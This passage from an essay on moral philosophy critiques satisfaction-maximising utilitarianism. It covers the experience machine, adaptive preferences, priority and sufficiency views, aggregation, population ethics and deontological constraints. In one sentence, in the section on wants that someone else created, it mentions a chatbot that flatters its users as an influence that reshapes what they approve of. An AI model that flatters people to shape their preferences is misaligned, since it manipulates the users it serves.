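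Weijers found that 42% of 140 Americans would enter an experience machine, but that 68% of another 101 would do so if all their family and friends had already entered their own. Much of the attraction of the real world seems to be the people in it. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that made people's lives more pleasant but did not change their perception of the world, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Many people seem to object less to artificial pleasure than to losing touch with what is going on around them.

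*The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence against the idea that philosophers' training protects them from these biases. De Brigard restates his case in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adding risk aversion as a possible explanation. But the evidence does not support that title, because people overwhelmingly choose reality when pleasure is equal, even though many will trade some reality for more pleasure. A filter that excluded all pleasures with false causes would be too strict for most people, but having no filter would leave out something they care about.

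### Wants that adapt to deprivation

In *Sour grapes*, his chapter in Sen and Williams's 1982 collection, the political theorist Jon Elster argued that the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour poses a problem for every variety of utilitarianism. The fox has stopped wanting the grapes because he cannot have them, so his preference is a poor reason for leaving him without them, even though keeping them from him seems to take nothing away.

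LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster used *adaptive preference* quite narrowly, for cases like that of his fox, who once wanted the grapes and unconsciously talks himself out of wanting them because the frustration hurts. Other writers use the term more broadly, to include people who are more content than their circumstances warrant because they have never known anything else.

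Sen had this wider problem in mind when he drew attention to a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Hardly any of the widows did, although widows were generally among the most deprived people in Bengal. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They did not consider their situation unhealthy until a government programme gave them information about it.

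A satisfaction maximiser could easily neglect such women. Suppose it can fund either a clinic in their village or a concert hall in a city whose residents have complained for years about having nowhere to hear music. If it measures satisfaction by asking people what they want or how they rate their lives, it may choose the hall.

Ignoring every want that people have lowered to fit their circumstances would exclude too much. Someone who loses the use of her legs and gives up mountaineering for chess has adapted to what is possible, but we would not tell her that her love of chess doesn't count. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* argues that Elster, Sen and Nussbaum all overlook what is good about adapting, though it accepts that we should be cautious about giving such preferences certain roles in politics. Elster himself objected to desires adapting without a person's awareness,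 not to people deliberately shaping their desires to suit their situation. We could therefore ask whether someone would keep a want after learning how they came to have it. The chess player probably would, but the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, might not.

### Malice and preferences about other people

An informed person can still be spiteful. Ann gloats over Ben's lower pay in scheme X without being mistaken about anything. Harsanyi excluded such pleasure because he thought that utilitarians add up satisfaction out of goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill gives us no reason to help one person hurt another. Ann remains a member of the moral community, but her ill will towards Ben should not count towards the total.

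Harsanyi's exclusion of envy and resentment can work in Ann's favour. Suppose Ben's satisfaction under X would be 4, but his anger at Ann's higher pay reduces it to 1. If we exclude his anger and the 8 points Ann gets from gloating, X is worth 2 + 4 = 6 and Y is still worth 5, so the employer should choose X after all. Ben could object that he is angry because it is unfair to pay him less than Ann for the same work, and that this isn't envy. Whether his anger should count depends on whether the pay is fair, which we cannot work out from the satisfaction figures.

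The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed filtering out a wider range of preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He separated *personal* preferences, which are about what a person gets, from *external* preferences, which are about what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some residents who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that counting their support gives the swimmers' wishes extra weight because other people approve of them. He thought this was unfair even though nobody is malicious. Sen had already shown that deferring to people's preferences about each other's private lives can conflict with even a minimal right to decide such matters for oneself.

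The town may not be counting anyone twice, since each non-swimmer has one preference and gets one vote. The filter would also remove a mother's wish that her son should do well, which most people would find strange to ignore. And personal and external preferences can be hard to separate. A bigot who wants to work only with people of his own race has a preference about his own working day, but only because of what he thinks of others. Dworkin accepted that no political process could reliably pick out external preferences, which was one of his reasons for turning to rights.

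The political theorist Robert Goodin gave this kind of correction a name in his essay *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He defended filtering the preferences that go into a collective decision, which he distinguished from filtering the decision's outcomes, as constitutional rights do. He thought people would often launder their own preferences, because someone who has to argue for a policy in public tends to drop motives they would be ashamed to admit.

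### Wants that someone else created

A fulfilled preference is just a match between the world and what a person wants, a definition that *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* also uses. We can therefore satisfy someone either by changing the world to match what they want or by getting them to want what is already there. Maximising fulfilled preferences does not by itself favour the first way, and the second may be easier.

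The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar complaint about business in *The Affluent Society* (1958). If a firm advertises a product until people want it and then sells it to them, he argued, the fact that the product meets a want does not justify making it. Friedrich Hayek, another economist, replied that the same argument would apply to novels and symphonies. Hardly anyone is born wanting them. We want them because other people wrote them and taught us to enjoy them, and they are no less valuable for that.

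Hayek's reply rules out any filter that removes every want with an outside source. A narrower filter would apply the same test as for the fox, and count a want only if people would keep it once they knew how they had acquired it. A reader will usually be grateful to learn that a teacher gave her a taste for novels, but a gambler may well be angry to learn that a casino designed its machines to keep him playing. The test is less useful when the influence also changes what people approve of, as with a skilled propagandist and perhaps a chatbot that flatters its users.

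Judging everything by the preferences people had before anyone influenced them would prevent this, but a school that taught children to love music would then get no credit for their later enjoyment, because they did not want music when they arrived.

### Replacing satisfaction

Some philosophers conclude that we should replace satisfaction as the measure of well-being instead of correcting it. On an *objective list* theory, certain things, such as knowledge, friendship, health and achievement, make a person's life better whether or not the person wants them. Pleasure is usually on the list too. Rawls described a man who is clever enough to do mathematics but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If he is well informed and still wants to do this, his desire passes the informed-desire test. Most list theorists would say he is missing a great deal.

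One can still add up the items on a list and maximise the total, provided one can say how much friendship is worth a given amount of knowledge. Different lists and weights will give different answers, and one cannot use people's preferences to choose between them if the list is meant to be independent of those preferences.

Sen instead wanted public policy to look at what people are able to do and be. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* quotes his definition of *functionings* as the living conditions we can achieve and *capabilities* as our ability to achieve them. Being well nourished is a functioning. A fasting person and a starving person both lack it, but only the fasting person has the capability, because she could eat if she chose. Under this approach, the widows' cheerful answers would not hide their poor health.

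Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities and left the choice to public discussion. Nussbaum listed ten, including bodily health, practical reason and play, and argued that governments owe every citizen at least a minimum of each. Her proposal abandons the sum rather than correcting its inputs, because a large surplus of play for some people cannot make up for a lack of health in others.

### Where the standard comes from

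A theory that excludes some satisfactions needs a standard for choosing which ones count. The theory is still about people's satisfaction if the standard is what they would want on reflection. But if the standard is someone else's view of a good life or a decent wish, satisfaction alone no longer determines how well a person's life is going or how much it should count.

Most people want their friends to be real friends, so a maximiser of fulfilled preferences already counts illusory friendship as a loss. But 16% of the students who read Nozick's experience machine scenario did not choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an ordinary desire theory implies that people who want to enter the machine would be better off inside. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) likewise questions the common view that the machine is a problem only for hedonists. Nozick appealed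 to a standard outside people's preferences, insisting that contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it".

Better information is sometimes enough to correct adaptive preferences. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds when they learned more about their health, so a maximiser could have counted what they would want once informed. A harder case is a woman who knows the alternatives well and still asks for very little. A maximiser who counts informed desires would accept her answer, but Nussbaum would say that she should have the capabilities anyway. We also cannot always settle the question by letting people try another life and asking them afterwards, because ten years in a convent and ten years in a bank might each leave the same woman glad that she had gone there.

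Critics say that outside standards are paternalistic because they allow an official who has never carried water to tell a village woman that her contentment doesn't count. Harsanyi took this objection seriously. He held that a person's own preferences are the only ultimate test of what is good for them, and he thought his corrections were consistent with this test because they aimed at what people would want if they were thinking clearly.

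Defenders of capabilities reply that they offer people options without forcing anyone to use them. If the village has clean water and a clinic, a woman can still ignore both. Defenders can add that somebody has already shaped her preferences, and that taking those preferences at face value leaves that person's influence in place. This is a good reply for a government that builds clinics, but it is less help to a satisfaction maximiser, which has to act on its corrected total. If the maximiser decides that the painter would choose accountancy with better information, his actual wish to paint no longer counts. It should then steer him towards accountancy unless the unhappiness this caused him would outweigh the gain. It may still have practical reasons to leave him alone, because people usually know more about their own lives than anyone who wants to manage them.

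Excluding malice is not paternalistic, because nobody ignores Ann's gloating for Ann's own good. Some people are ashamed of their spite and would be glad to have it left out. But if Ann has thought about it carefully and still enjoys Ben's low pay, her own preferences give us no reason to leave her pleasure out of the sum. The reason has to come from a view about how people should treat each other.

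## Giving weight to who gets the satisfaction

Even after we have corrected everybody's satisfaction in whatever way we think best, a satisfaction maximiser will add up the results and ignore who has what. Many philosophers think an ethical system must also give weight to who gets the satisfaction, because two societies with the same total can treat their members very differently.

### One life and many lives

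Most of us will put up with a loss now for a larger gain later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* gives the example of going to the dentist, which is unpleasant but saves the patient from something worse. Utilitarians reason the same way about groups, so they will accept a loss for Ben if it produces a larger gain for Ann.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, thought that the most natural route to utilitarianism was to make choices for a society the way one person makes choices for himself, and that this was a mistake. He described an imaginary spectator who feels everybody's desires as if they were his own and then satisfies them as fully as he can, like a shopper with a limited budget. Because this merges many people into one, Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A patient who suffers in the dentist's chair later enjoys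 healthy teeth, but if Ben loses so that Ann can gain, her gain does nothing to make up for his loss.

Rawls also doubted that people who regard one another as equals would agree to a principle that might give some of them worse lives just to increase the total. He expected them to choose equal basic rights and to allow inequalities of wealth and authority only if these benefit everyone, especially the least advantaged.

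A utilitarian can reply that the spectator is only one way of arriving at the sum. Harsanyi derived the sum from axioms about gambles, without merging people into one. The utilitarian can also point out that almost every policy makes some people worse off to benefit others. If the government taxes Ann to pay for Ben's wheelchair, Ben's gain does not compensate Ann for her loss, yet few followers of Rawls would object to the tax.

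So the fact that Ann and Ben are separate people does not rule out every trade between them. A critic has to explain which trades are wrong. That might depend on how well off each person already is. It might also depend on how much each stands to gain or lose, because a great many tiny gains may not justify one terrible loss.

### The utility monster

Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (Conversable Economist, 2019) reprints the passage, in which Nozick complained that utilitarianism seems to require that we all be "sacrificed in the monster's maw". If a slice of cake gives each of us 1 unit of satisfaction but gives the monster 100, however much it has already eaten, someone maximising total satisfaction will give the monster all the cake.

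The philosopher Derek Parfit answered in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we cannot really picture such a creature. If giving it all of humanity's resources would produce the largest total, its life would have to be millions of times more worth living than ours. Our reaction to something we can't imagine may not be good evidence about ethics. But the objection also applies to ordinary people, many of whom get more out of resources than others do.

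### Two people who use resources differently

Sen asked how a utilitarian would divide income between a disabled man and a man he called a "pleasure-wizard", who gets twice as much satisfaction from any income. As an illustration, suppose they share 100 units of income, and *x* units give the wizard a satisfaction of 2√*x* and the disabled man √*x*. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, so total satisfaction is largest when one more unit would add the same amount for either man. This happens when the wizard has 80 units and the disabled man has 20.

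The disabled man is then worse off because he gets less satisfaction from the same income and has less income. A priority weight for the worse off would move some of the income back to him. The table compares two such weights with other rules.

| Rule | Income: wizard, disabled man | Satisfaction: wizard, disabled man | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 80, 20 | 17.9, 4.5 | 22.4 |
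| Square roots of satisfaction | 61, 39 | 15.7, 6.2 | 21.9 |
| Equal income | 50, 50 | 14.1, 7.1 | 21.2 |
| −1 divided by satisfaction | 39, 61 | 12.4, 7.8 | 20.3 |
| Equal satisfaction | 20, 80 | 8.9, 8.9 | 17.9 |

The square-root weight nearly doubles the disabled man's income and reduces total satisfaction by only about 2%, but the wizard still has more income and more satisfaction. Making the two men equally satisfied reduces total satisfaction by a fifth.

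Sen acknowledged that a disabled person may well gain more from extra income than other people do, for example because he needs a wheelchair, and then a satisfaction maximiser would give him more. The objection applies only when someone is worse off and also gains less from the next unit of income. He thought that if being worse off counts for anything at all, that is enough to reject maximising total satisfaction, even if the worse-off person does not always take priority.

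If everyone got the same satisfaction from the same income, dividing a fixed amount of income to maximise total satisfaction would make them equally well off. Sen called this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the maximiser aims only at the total and would abandon equality as soon as people differed in how much satisfaction they got from income.

### Equality, priority and having enough

One can object to the wizard's share because it leaves the two men unequal, or because the disabled man is badly off. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit showed that these are different reasons.

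*Egalitarians*, in the sense used here, think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Parfit imagined a world whose two halves have never heard of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one case, half the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 145, so the average is lower. Because the halves don't know about each other, the inequality in the first case cannot cause envy or let one half dominate the other. Anyone who prefers the second case because it is more equal must therefore think that inequality is bad apart from its effects.

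This view faces the *levelling-down objection*. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be good in one way, because it would remove the inequality between sighted and blind people, even though it would help nobody. Egalitarians can reply that it would still be terrible overall, since they value other things besides equality. But Parfit's point was that many people cannot see anything good about it.

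Some egalitarians avoid the objection by holding that inequality is unjust only when someone has done wrong, for instance by sharing out goods unfairly. They have no reason to welcome a disaster that makes everyone equally badly off. But they also cannot object to the inequality between the two halves of the world, because nobody caused it.

*Prioritarians* think that benefiting people matters more the worse off those people are. In place of the plain sum, they rank outcomes by

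V(*x*) = *f*(*u*₁(*x*)) + *f*(*u*₂(*x*)) + … + *f*(*u*ₙ(*x*))

where *f* always rises with satisfaction, but rises more slowly as satisfaction increases. The square root is one example. If *f*(*u*) is simply *u*, the formula gives the utilitarian total again. Because *f* always rises, making someone worse off without helping anyone else always lowers V, so prioritarians see nothing good in levelling down.

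The formula also contains no comparison between people. Parfit's analogy was that people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a prioritarian cares about a sick man because of how badly his life is going, whether or not anyone else's is going better.

Giving more weight to the satisfaction of the worse off is different from recognising that money usually does more for the poor, though the two are easily confused. *On giving priority to the worse off* (Parfit, 1991) distinguishes the claim that extra resources bring us less satisfaction the more we have from the claim that extra satisfaction matters less morally the more we have. Utilitarians already take the first into account, and prioritarians accept both.

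How much priority to give the worse off is a harder question. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where the first would flourish. Nagel thought there was a strong egalitarian case for the city, though other considerations might outweigh it. Parfit put the children's levels of satisfaction at 20 and 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 to 30, and it still comes out ahead if we add the square roots of the levels instead. Even if we add −1 divided by each level, which gives much more priority to the worse off, the city is only just ahead. Someone who is sure that the family should move to the city must therefore give the worse-off child a great deal of priority.

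Priority weights also require more information than a sum does, because a prioritarian has to know how well off people are in absolute terms, as well as how much they would gain or lose. In the earlier pay schemes, X gives Ann 10 and Ben 1, while Y gives them 3 and 2, and Y ranked higher under the steep weight. If we move the zero point of the scale so that every level is 10 points higher, X ranks higher under the same weight. X has the larger sum either way, because the change adds 20 to both totals.

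The worst-off rule is the extreme case. Sen used the name *leximin* for a version that breaks ties by looking at the second worst off, and so on. Leximin would keep resources from the utility monster, but it could still direct all of them to one person. Suppose a patient is in constant agony, we can help her only very slightly and at enormous expense, and she will remain the worst-off person whatever we do. The rule requires us to spend everything we have on her before we help anyone else.

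Other philosophers think what matters is whether people have enough, a view called *sufficientarianism*. Crisp (2003) argued that the priority view can let small benefits for already well-off people outweigh a large benefit for the worst off. He proposed that we give priority to people below a threshold of well-being, the point at which a compassionate and impartial spectator would stop feeling concern for them. Above it, nobody has priority, so we need not favour a millionaire over a billionaire.

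The difficulty is deciding where to put the threshold and justifying why so much should change there. If it is 50 and we care only about how many people reach it, we would raise one person from 49 to 50 rather than another from 10 to 45. Crisp avoided this by giving more weight to people further below the line, but someone at 49 still takes priority over any number of people at 51. A prioritarian weight avoids this jump because it falls gradually as people become better off.

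### A safe option that is worse for everyone

The main drawback of the priority view appears when we don't know how things will turn out. Suppose we can either put everyone at 45 for certain or toss a single coin that puts everyone at 100 on heads and at 0 on tails. The toss gives each person an expected satisfaction of 50, so if expected satisfaction measures how good a gamble is for someone, the toss is better for each of them.

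A prioritarian who adds the square roots of people's satisfaction, then averages over the possible results, will choose a certain 45 for everyone over a coin flip that gives everyone either 100 or 0. The square root of 45 is about 6.7, while the square roots of 100 and 0 average 5. But the coin flip gives each person an average of 50, so the choice breaks Harsanyi's rule that what is better for everyone is better overall. Equality does not justify the choice, because everyone ends up equal however the coin lands.

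The same thing happens if Ann is the only person in the world. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised this kind of objection in 2009. They argued that if Ann alone will bear the risk, it is reasonable to choose whatever is best for her in expectation. The priority view makes us more cautious on her behalf than she has reason to be for herself. They thought cases where two people have competing claims were different, because one person can complain about being left worse off than the other.

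A prioritarian could instead apply the weight to each person's expected satisfaction. The coin toss would then rank higher, because the square root of 50 is about 7.1. But this version also ranks the earlier toss between 11 for Ann and 11 for Ben above giving them 5 each, a result many people wanted a priority weight to prevent.

In *Another defence of the priority view*, Parfit (2012) addressed the objection and discussed whether actual benefits matter more than expected ones. McCarthy defends the basic idea that it matters more to benefit people who are worse off, but argues that the priority view itself fails on ethical and conceptual grounds. A prioritarian can still say that preventing a disaster is worth some loss in expectation, which is reasonable when people have no choice about the risk but much harder to say to people who understand the gamble and would all take it.

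### Adding up small benefits

Priority weights do not address the other worry, that a great many tiny gains could outweigh one terrible loss. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A technician called Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed, and he is getting painful electric shocks. To free him now, we must interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Otherwise he must wait an hour until the match ends.

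Scanlon thought we should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. Suppose the extra hour would cause Jones to lose 1,000 units of satisfaction and the interruption would cause each viewer to lose a hundredth of a unit. A satisfaction maximiser would then leave him there if there were more than 100,000 viewers. If we count his suffering a hundred times over because he is so much worse off, the threshold rises to 10 million viewers, which a World Cup match can easily exceed.

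Scanlon wanted us to act on principles that we could justify to each person separately. No viewer could reasonably say that missing fifteen minutes of football is worse than what Jones is going through, and no one suffers the viewers' combined loss. But if we only compare people one to one, it is hard to explain why we should save five lives rather than one. Scanlon suggested that each extra person can break a tie between equal claims. This does not help when the claims are close but unequal, as when we must choose between saving one person's life and preventing a thousand people from being paralysed.

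Voorhoeve and others therefore defend *limited aggregation*, the view that we may add up smaller claims against a larger one only if each smaller claim is serious enough by comparison. Enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death, but no number of interrupted football matches could.

Critics have found several inconsistencies in this view. Suppose we can save one person's life, save the legs of 50 people, or prevent 5,000 people from breaking an arm. Suppose also that a lost leg is serious enough to count against a death, and a broken arm against a lost leg, but a broken arm is not serious enough to count against a death. If the numbers are large enough, on this view we should choose the legs over the life and the arms over the legs. But we should also choose the life over the arms, so our preferences are circular.

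If we can save either the arms or the legs, we should save the arms. If saving the life is a third option, the arms no longer count, and we should save the legs. Adding an option we don't take has changed which of the other two we should choose. Patrick Tomlin raised a related problem in 2017. Suppose we add one life to each side, so that we can save either a life and 5,000 arms or a different life and 50 legs. The two lives seem to cancel out. But the arms are now weighed against a life, so they stop counting, and we should save the life and the legs instead.

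Defenders can answer that limited aggregation is a view about what we owe people, and that what we owe someone may depend on whom they are competing with. I may have to give up my seat to someone on crutches even though I could fairly have kept it from anyone else on the bus. If so, there need not be one ranking of outcomes that is correct for every set of options. This answer is coherent, but it means we can't turn limited aggregation into a better total for a maximiser to aim at. It would have to serve as a rule about which options the maximiser may choose.

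The philosopher Alastair Norcross also pointed out that we already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people would rather get home sooner. Each driver takes a small risk for a small benefit, and might sensibly accept the same terms for televised football if nobody knew in advance who would be trapped. A follower of Scanlon can say that once Jones is in pain, the odds he faced that morning do not justify leaving him there. As in the case of the safe 45, the disagreement is about whether we owe people good prospects or good results.

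### Which beings, and how many of them

To apply any of these rules, we need to know whose lives we are comparing. Bentham thought that any creature that can suffer should count, and a sum of satisfaction can easily include animals. Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, agreed that animals count for something, though he admitted that this is hard to prove, even for people. Rawls accepted that a theory based on an agreement between people seems to leave out how we should treat animals.

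Including animals causes a problem for the priority view. If a mouse's life contains far less satisfaction than a human life, mice are among the worst off, and a small benefit to a mouse might count for more than a larger benefit to a person. A prioritarian could instead judge how well off each animal is relative to how well its kind can do, but would then need a reason for treating the same level of satisfaction differently in mice and people.

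The number of beings may also depend on what we choose. Course notes from Pomona College quote Sidgwick's view that the population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, even if the average falls. A world of 10 billion people, each at a happiness level of 80, has a total of 800 billion. A world of more than 800 billion people at a level of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, has a larger total. On Sidgwick's view the second world is better, a result Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*. The huge population resembles Nozick's monster but is easier to imagine.

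A priority weight makes this worse. If we add the square roots of people's satisfaction levels, the 10 billion happy people score about 89 billion, so 90 billion people at a level of 1 are enough to score higher.

Maximising the average avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but has strange results of its own. Nozick observed that it would allow someone to kill everyone else if this made him ecstatic. And if everyone alive is in agony at −100, creating more people at −90 would raise the average, even though it only adds more people in agony.

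Parfit's conclusion is also surprisingly hard to reject without giving up something else. If we add another 10 billion people at 40 to the 10 billion at 80, the world does not seem worse, because the new people have good lives and the first group loses nothing. If we then move all 20 billion to 65, the total and the average both rise, and everyone is equal. If we still prefer the original world, we have to say that adding the people at 40 made things worse. If we don't prefer it, we can repeat the steps until everyone's life is barely worth living.

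The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". This view is appealing, but hard to turn into a ranking. If having no child is exactly as good as having a child whose satisfaction will be 50, and exactly as good as having one whose satisfaction will be 90, then having the first child is as good as having the second, which few parents would accept.

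*A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige 1998) develops this idea more systematically. Fehige argues that creating a preference and satisfying it is no better than not creating it. Suppose we paint a tree in Sydney red and give a woman a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. She now has one more satisfied preference, but we have not done her any good. In Fehige's view, only avoiding frustrated preferences matters. The enormous population in Parfit's example presumably has a great many, so it is worse than the smaller, happier one. It is also better to have a child with fewer frustrated preferences than one with more.

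Fehige's view would stop a satisfaction maximiser from creating wants, or people, just to satisfy them. But on this view, nothing that goes well in a new life counts in favour of creating it. If someone would get everything she ever wanted except one sunny birthday, her life would add one frustrated preference and nothing to outweigh it, so it would be better, other things being equal, if she were never born. By the same reasoning, no world could be better than one with nobody in it, which is at least as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion.

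## Rights as limits on maximising

A filter or a priority weight changes which outcome a maximiser aims for, but still allows any means of reaching it. Many philosophers think that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. This view is called *deontology*. Kamm (2024) explains that deontologists deny that it is always right to bring about the greater good, but can accept that consequences matter too.

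### The surgeon and the five patients

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, asked why we may not kill someone to get spare parts for people who need them. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, expanded this into a case about a surgeon with five dying patients, two of whom need a lung each, two a kidney each and one a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks him to give up his organs, and he refuses. Everyone Thomson asked thought it would be wrong to operate anyway.

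Suppose each of the six will have a satisfaction of 50 if they live and 0 if they die. Operating then gives a total of 250, and not operating gives 50. Filtering out mistaken or malicious preferences makes no difference, because the patients' wish to live is neither. Giving priority to the worse off by adding the square roots of the levels doesn't help either, because operating still scores higher, by about 35 to 7. Leximin also favours operating, because the worst-off person has 0 either way, but the second worst-off has 50 if we operate and 0 if we don't.

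People would avoid check-ups if surgeons behaved like this, so a utilitarian has good reason to want a firm rule against it. But deontologists think the operation would be wrong even if nobody found out.

Foot's explanation was that our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them. If one patient needs a whole dose of a scarce drug and five others need a fifth of a dose each, we are choosing only whom to help, and she thought we should help the five. The driver of a runaway tram who can steer towards five workmen or towards one will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The surgeon, however, would injure one person to help others.

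Foot was arguing against the *doctrine of double effect*, a Catholic principle that sometimes permits us to cause a harm we foresee, but not one we aim at. She imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release deadly fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The sixth patient's death would be an unwanted side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong.

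Thomson found a problem with Foot's explanation. Suppose the tram driver has fainted, and a bystander can throw a switch that will send the tram towards the one workman. She would kill him by throwing the switch, but would merely let five people die by doing nothing. Thomson thought the bystander may throw it, so killing one person cannot always be worse than letting five die. In Thomson's view, the bystander may act because she redirects a danger that already exists, and because turning a tram does not in itself violate anybody's rights. Pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the tram is different, because we have no right to push him even if he comes to no harm. But Thomson admitted that she could not clearly explain why redirecting a danger should be an exception.

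### Limits on what we may choose

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick called rights *side constraints* on action. A satisfaction maximiser picks whichever available option has the largest total, but someone who accepts side constraints has to choose from the options that violate nobody's rights. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) similarly describes deontological theories as constraints on the set of possible actions. If a surgeon could save others by killing a patient for his organs, the operation would violate the patient's rights and so be ruled out, whether it would save five people or fifty.

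Essential Scholars (2022) compares these limits with the laws of physics. I can't be in two places at once, and in a different sense I "can't" murder Bob. I am physically able to murder him, but I have to plan my life as if that option were not there.

An agent could still maximise satisfaction within P, as an employer might choose the pay scheme with the largest total from among those that break no promises. This only works if P contains at least one option. If the employer has promised Ann scheme X and Ben scheme Y, every choice breaks a promise, so P is empty. Nozick mostly avoided this problem by recognising only *negative* rights, which require others to leave us alone but not to help us. However, he also thought these rights restrict the state, which may protect people from force, theft and fraud but may not redistribute income. It could not, for example, tax Ann to pay for Ben's wheelchair.

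Like Rawls, Nozick argued from the fact that people lead separate lives. I put up with a visit to the dentist because I benefit later. But if we sacrifice Ben for the good of society, there is no larger being called "society" that gains in the same way, so we have used Ben for the sake of other people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* argues that this reasoning is too quick. A utilitarian need not believe in any such being. She can start from the principle that we should minimise total harm, whoever bears it, and treat the dentist as a case involving only one person. Nozick has to say that my pain is worthwhile because the later benefit is mine. Even then, he has shown only that other people's gains do not make up for Ben's loss, and he still needs to argue that we would wrong Ben by imposing it on him.

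Nozick drew that further step from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat people "always as an end and never as a means only". The surgeon breaks this rule because he uses the young man's body without his consent. If the young man had freely offered his organs, many deontologists would judge the operation quite differently, even if each of the six people's satisfaction, and therefore the total, was exactly the same.

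Thomson suggested a rough test for whether we are using someone: whether our plan would still work if that person vanished beforehand. The surgeon's plan would not, but the bystander could still save the five if the workman on the other track disappeared. Thomson then imagined that the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the workman's body stops the tram from reaching them. The bystander now needs him, yet Thomson didn't think an extra bit of track could make it wrong to turn the tram. Some deontologists disagree. The gas case is also difficult for Kant's followers, because the hospital would not be using the sixth patient.

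Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, accuses Nozick of treating a limit that holds "to some extent" as if it held "entirely". We might agree that Ben's separate life sets some limit on what we may do to him for other people's benefit without accepting that no benefit could ever be large enough to justify harming him.

### Why not violate one right to protect five?

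Nozick rejected what he called a "utilitarianism of rights", the view that because rights are important, we should aim for as few violations of them as possible. Suppose a mob will kill five innocent people unless a sheriff frames and executes another innocent person. A sheriff who wanted to minimise violations would frame him. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* uses a case of this kind to explain that a right not to be killed forbids us to kill, but does not require us to do whatever would prevent killings.

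Foot pointed out that without some limit of this kind we would be at the mercy of bad people. A tyrant could make it our duty to torture one man by threatening to torture five. He would have no such power over someone who refuses to torture anyone, whatever the threat.

Even so, the refusal is puzzling, and this puzzle is known as the *paradox of deontology*. In *Deontology*, Rawling describes a consequentialist who thinks killing innocent people is bad, wants as few such killings as possible, and may therefore have to kill one person to prevent others from killing many. The deontologist agrees that these killings are terrible but lets more of them happen, even though the mob's five victims have the same right to life as the person the sheriff refuses to frame.

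One answer is that our reasons not to kill are *agent-relative*. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) explain in *Deontological ethics* that simple consequentialism is agent-neutral and deontology is agent-relative. An agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aim, such as reducing the number of killings. An agent-relative reason belongs to one particular person, so I have a special reason not to kill anyone myself. We already accept reasons like this in family life. Few people think a mother should neglect her own child if this would stop two other mothers from neglecting theirs.

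The answer removes the contradiction, but critics find it self-absorbed because it seems to let the sheriff avoid killing anyone himself while five people die. Thomson also imagined that the surgeon's five patients are dying because he poisoned them to inherit their money, and that he now regrets it. He will have killed five people if he does nothing, but only one if he takes the young man's organs. Thomson thought he still must not operate. So an agent-relative rule can't just require each of us to kill as few people as possible over a lifetime. It has to forbid killing now, even to prevent our own earlier acts from becoming killings, and Thomson found it hard to say why the present should matter so much.

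Kamm gave a different answer in the 1990s, based on the victim's status. If it were permissible to kill one innocent person to prevent five murders, everyone, including the five, would be someone whom others may sometimes kill for this purpose. If it is forbidden, each of us is more *inviolable*. The five keep this status even if they are murdered, because the murderer violates their right without removing it. So when the sheriff refuses to frame one man, he is respecting a status that all six share, not treating that man as more important than the five.

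The philosopher Shelly Kagan replied that another status worth having, besides inviolability, is being *saveable*, which means that others are allowed to do a great deal to rescue you. Allowing the sheriff to frame one person would make us all less inviolable but more saveable, and it isn't obvious that we should prefer to be inviolable. Another objection is that even if it would be good for us to have a high status, we might not have it. Kamm's argument gives a reason for the constraint that isn't about the agent's own purity, but it is most convincing to people who already think inviolability matters more than rescue.

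A more radical answer is that wrongs to different people do not add up, because nobody suffers all of them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had a similar doubt about Foot's scarce drug case. If a doctor gives the whole dose to one patient, she thought, none of the other five can say that the doctor wronged them, because each lost out to somebody who also needed it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) points out that if harms to different people don't add up either, we have no reason to steer a tram away from five people and towards one. We would also have no reason not to steer it away from the one and towards the five, and few deontologists will accept these conclusions.

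### Two readers and one book

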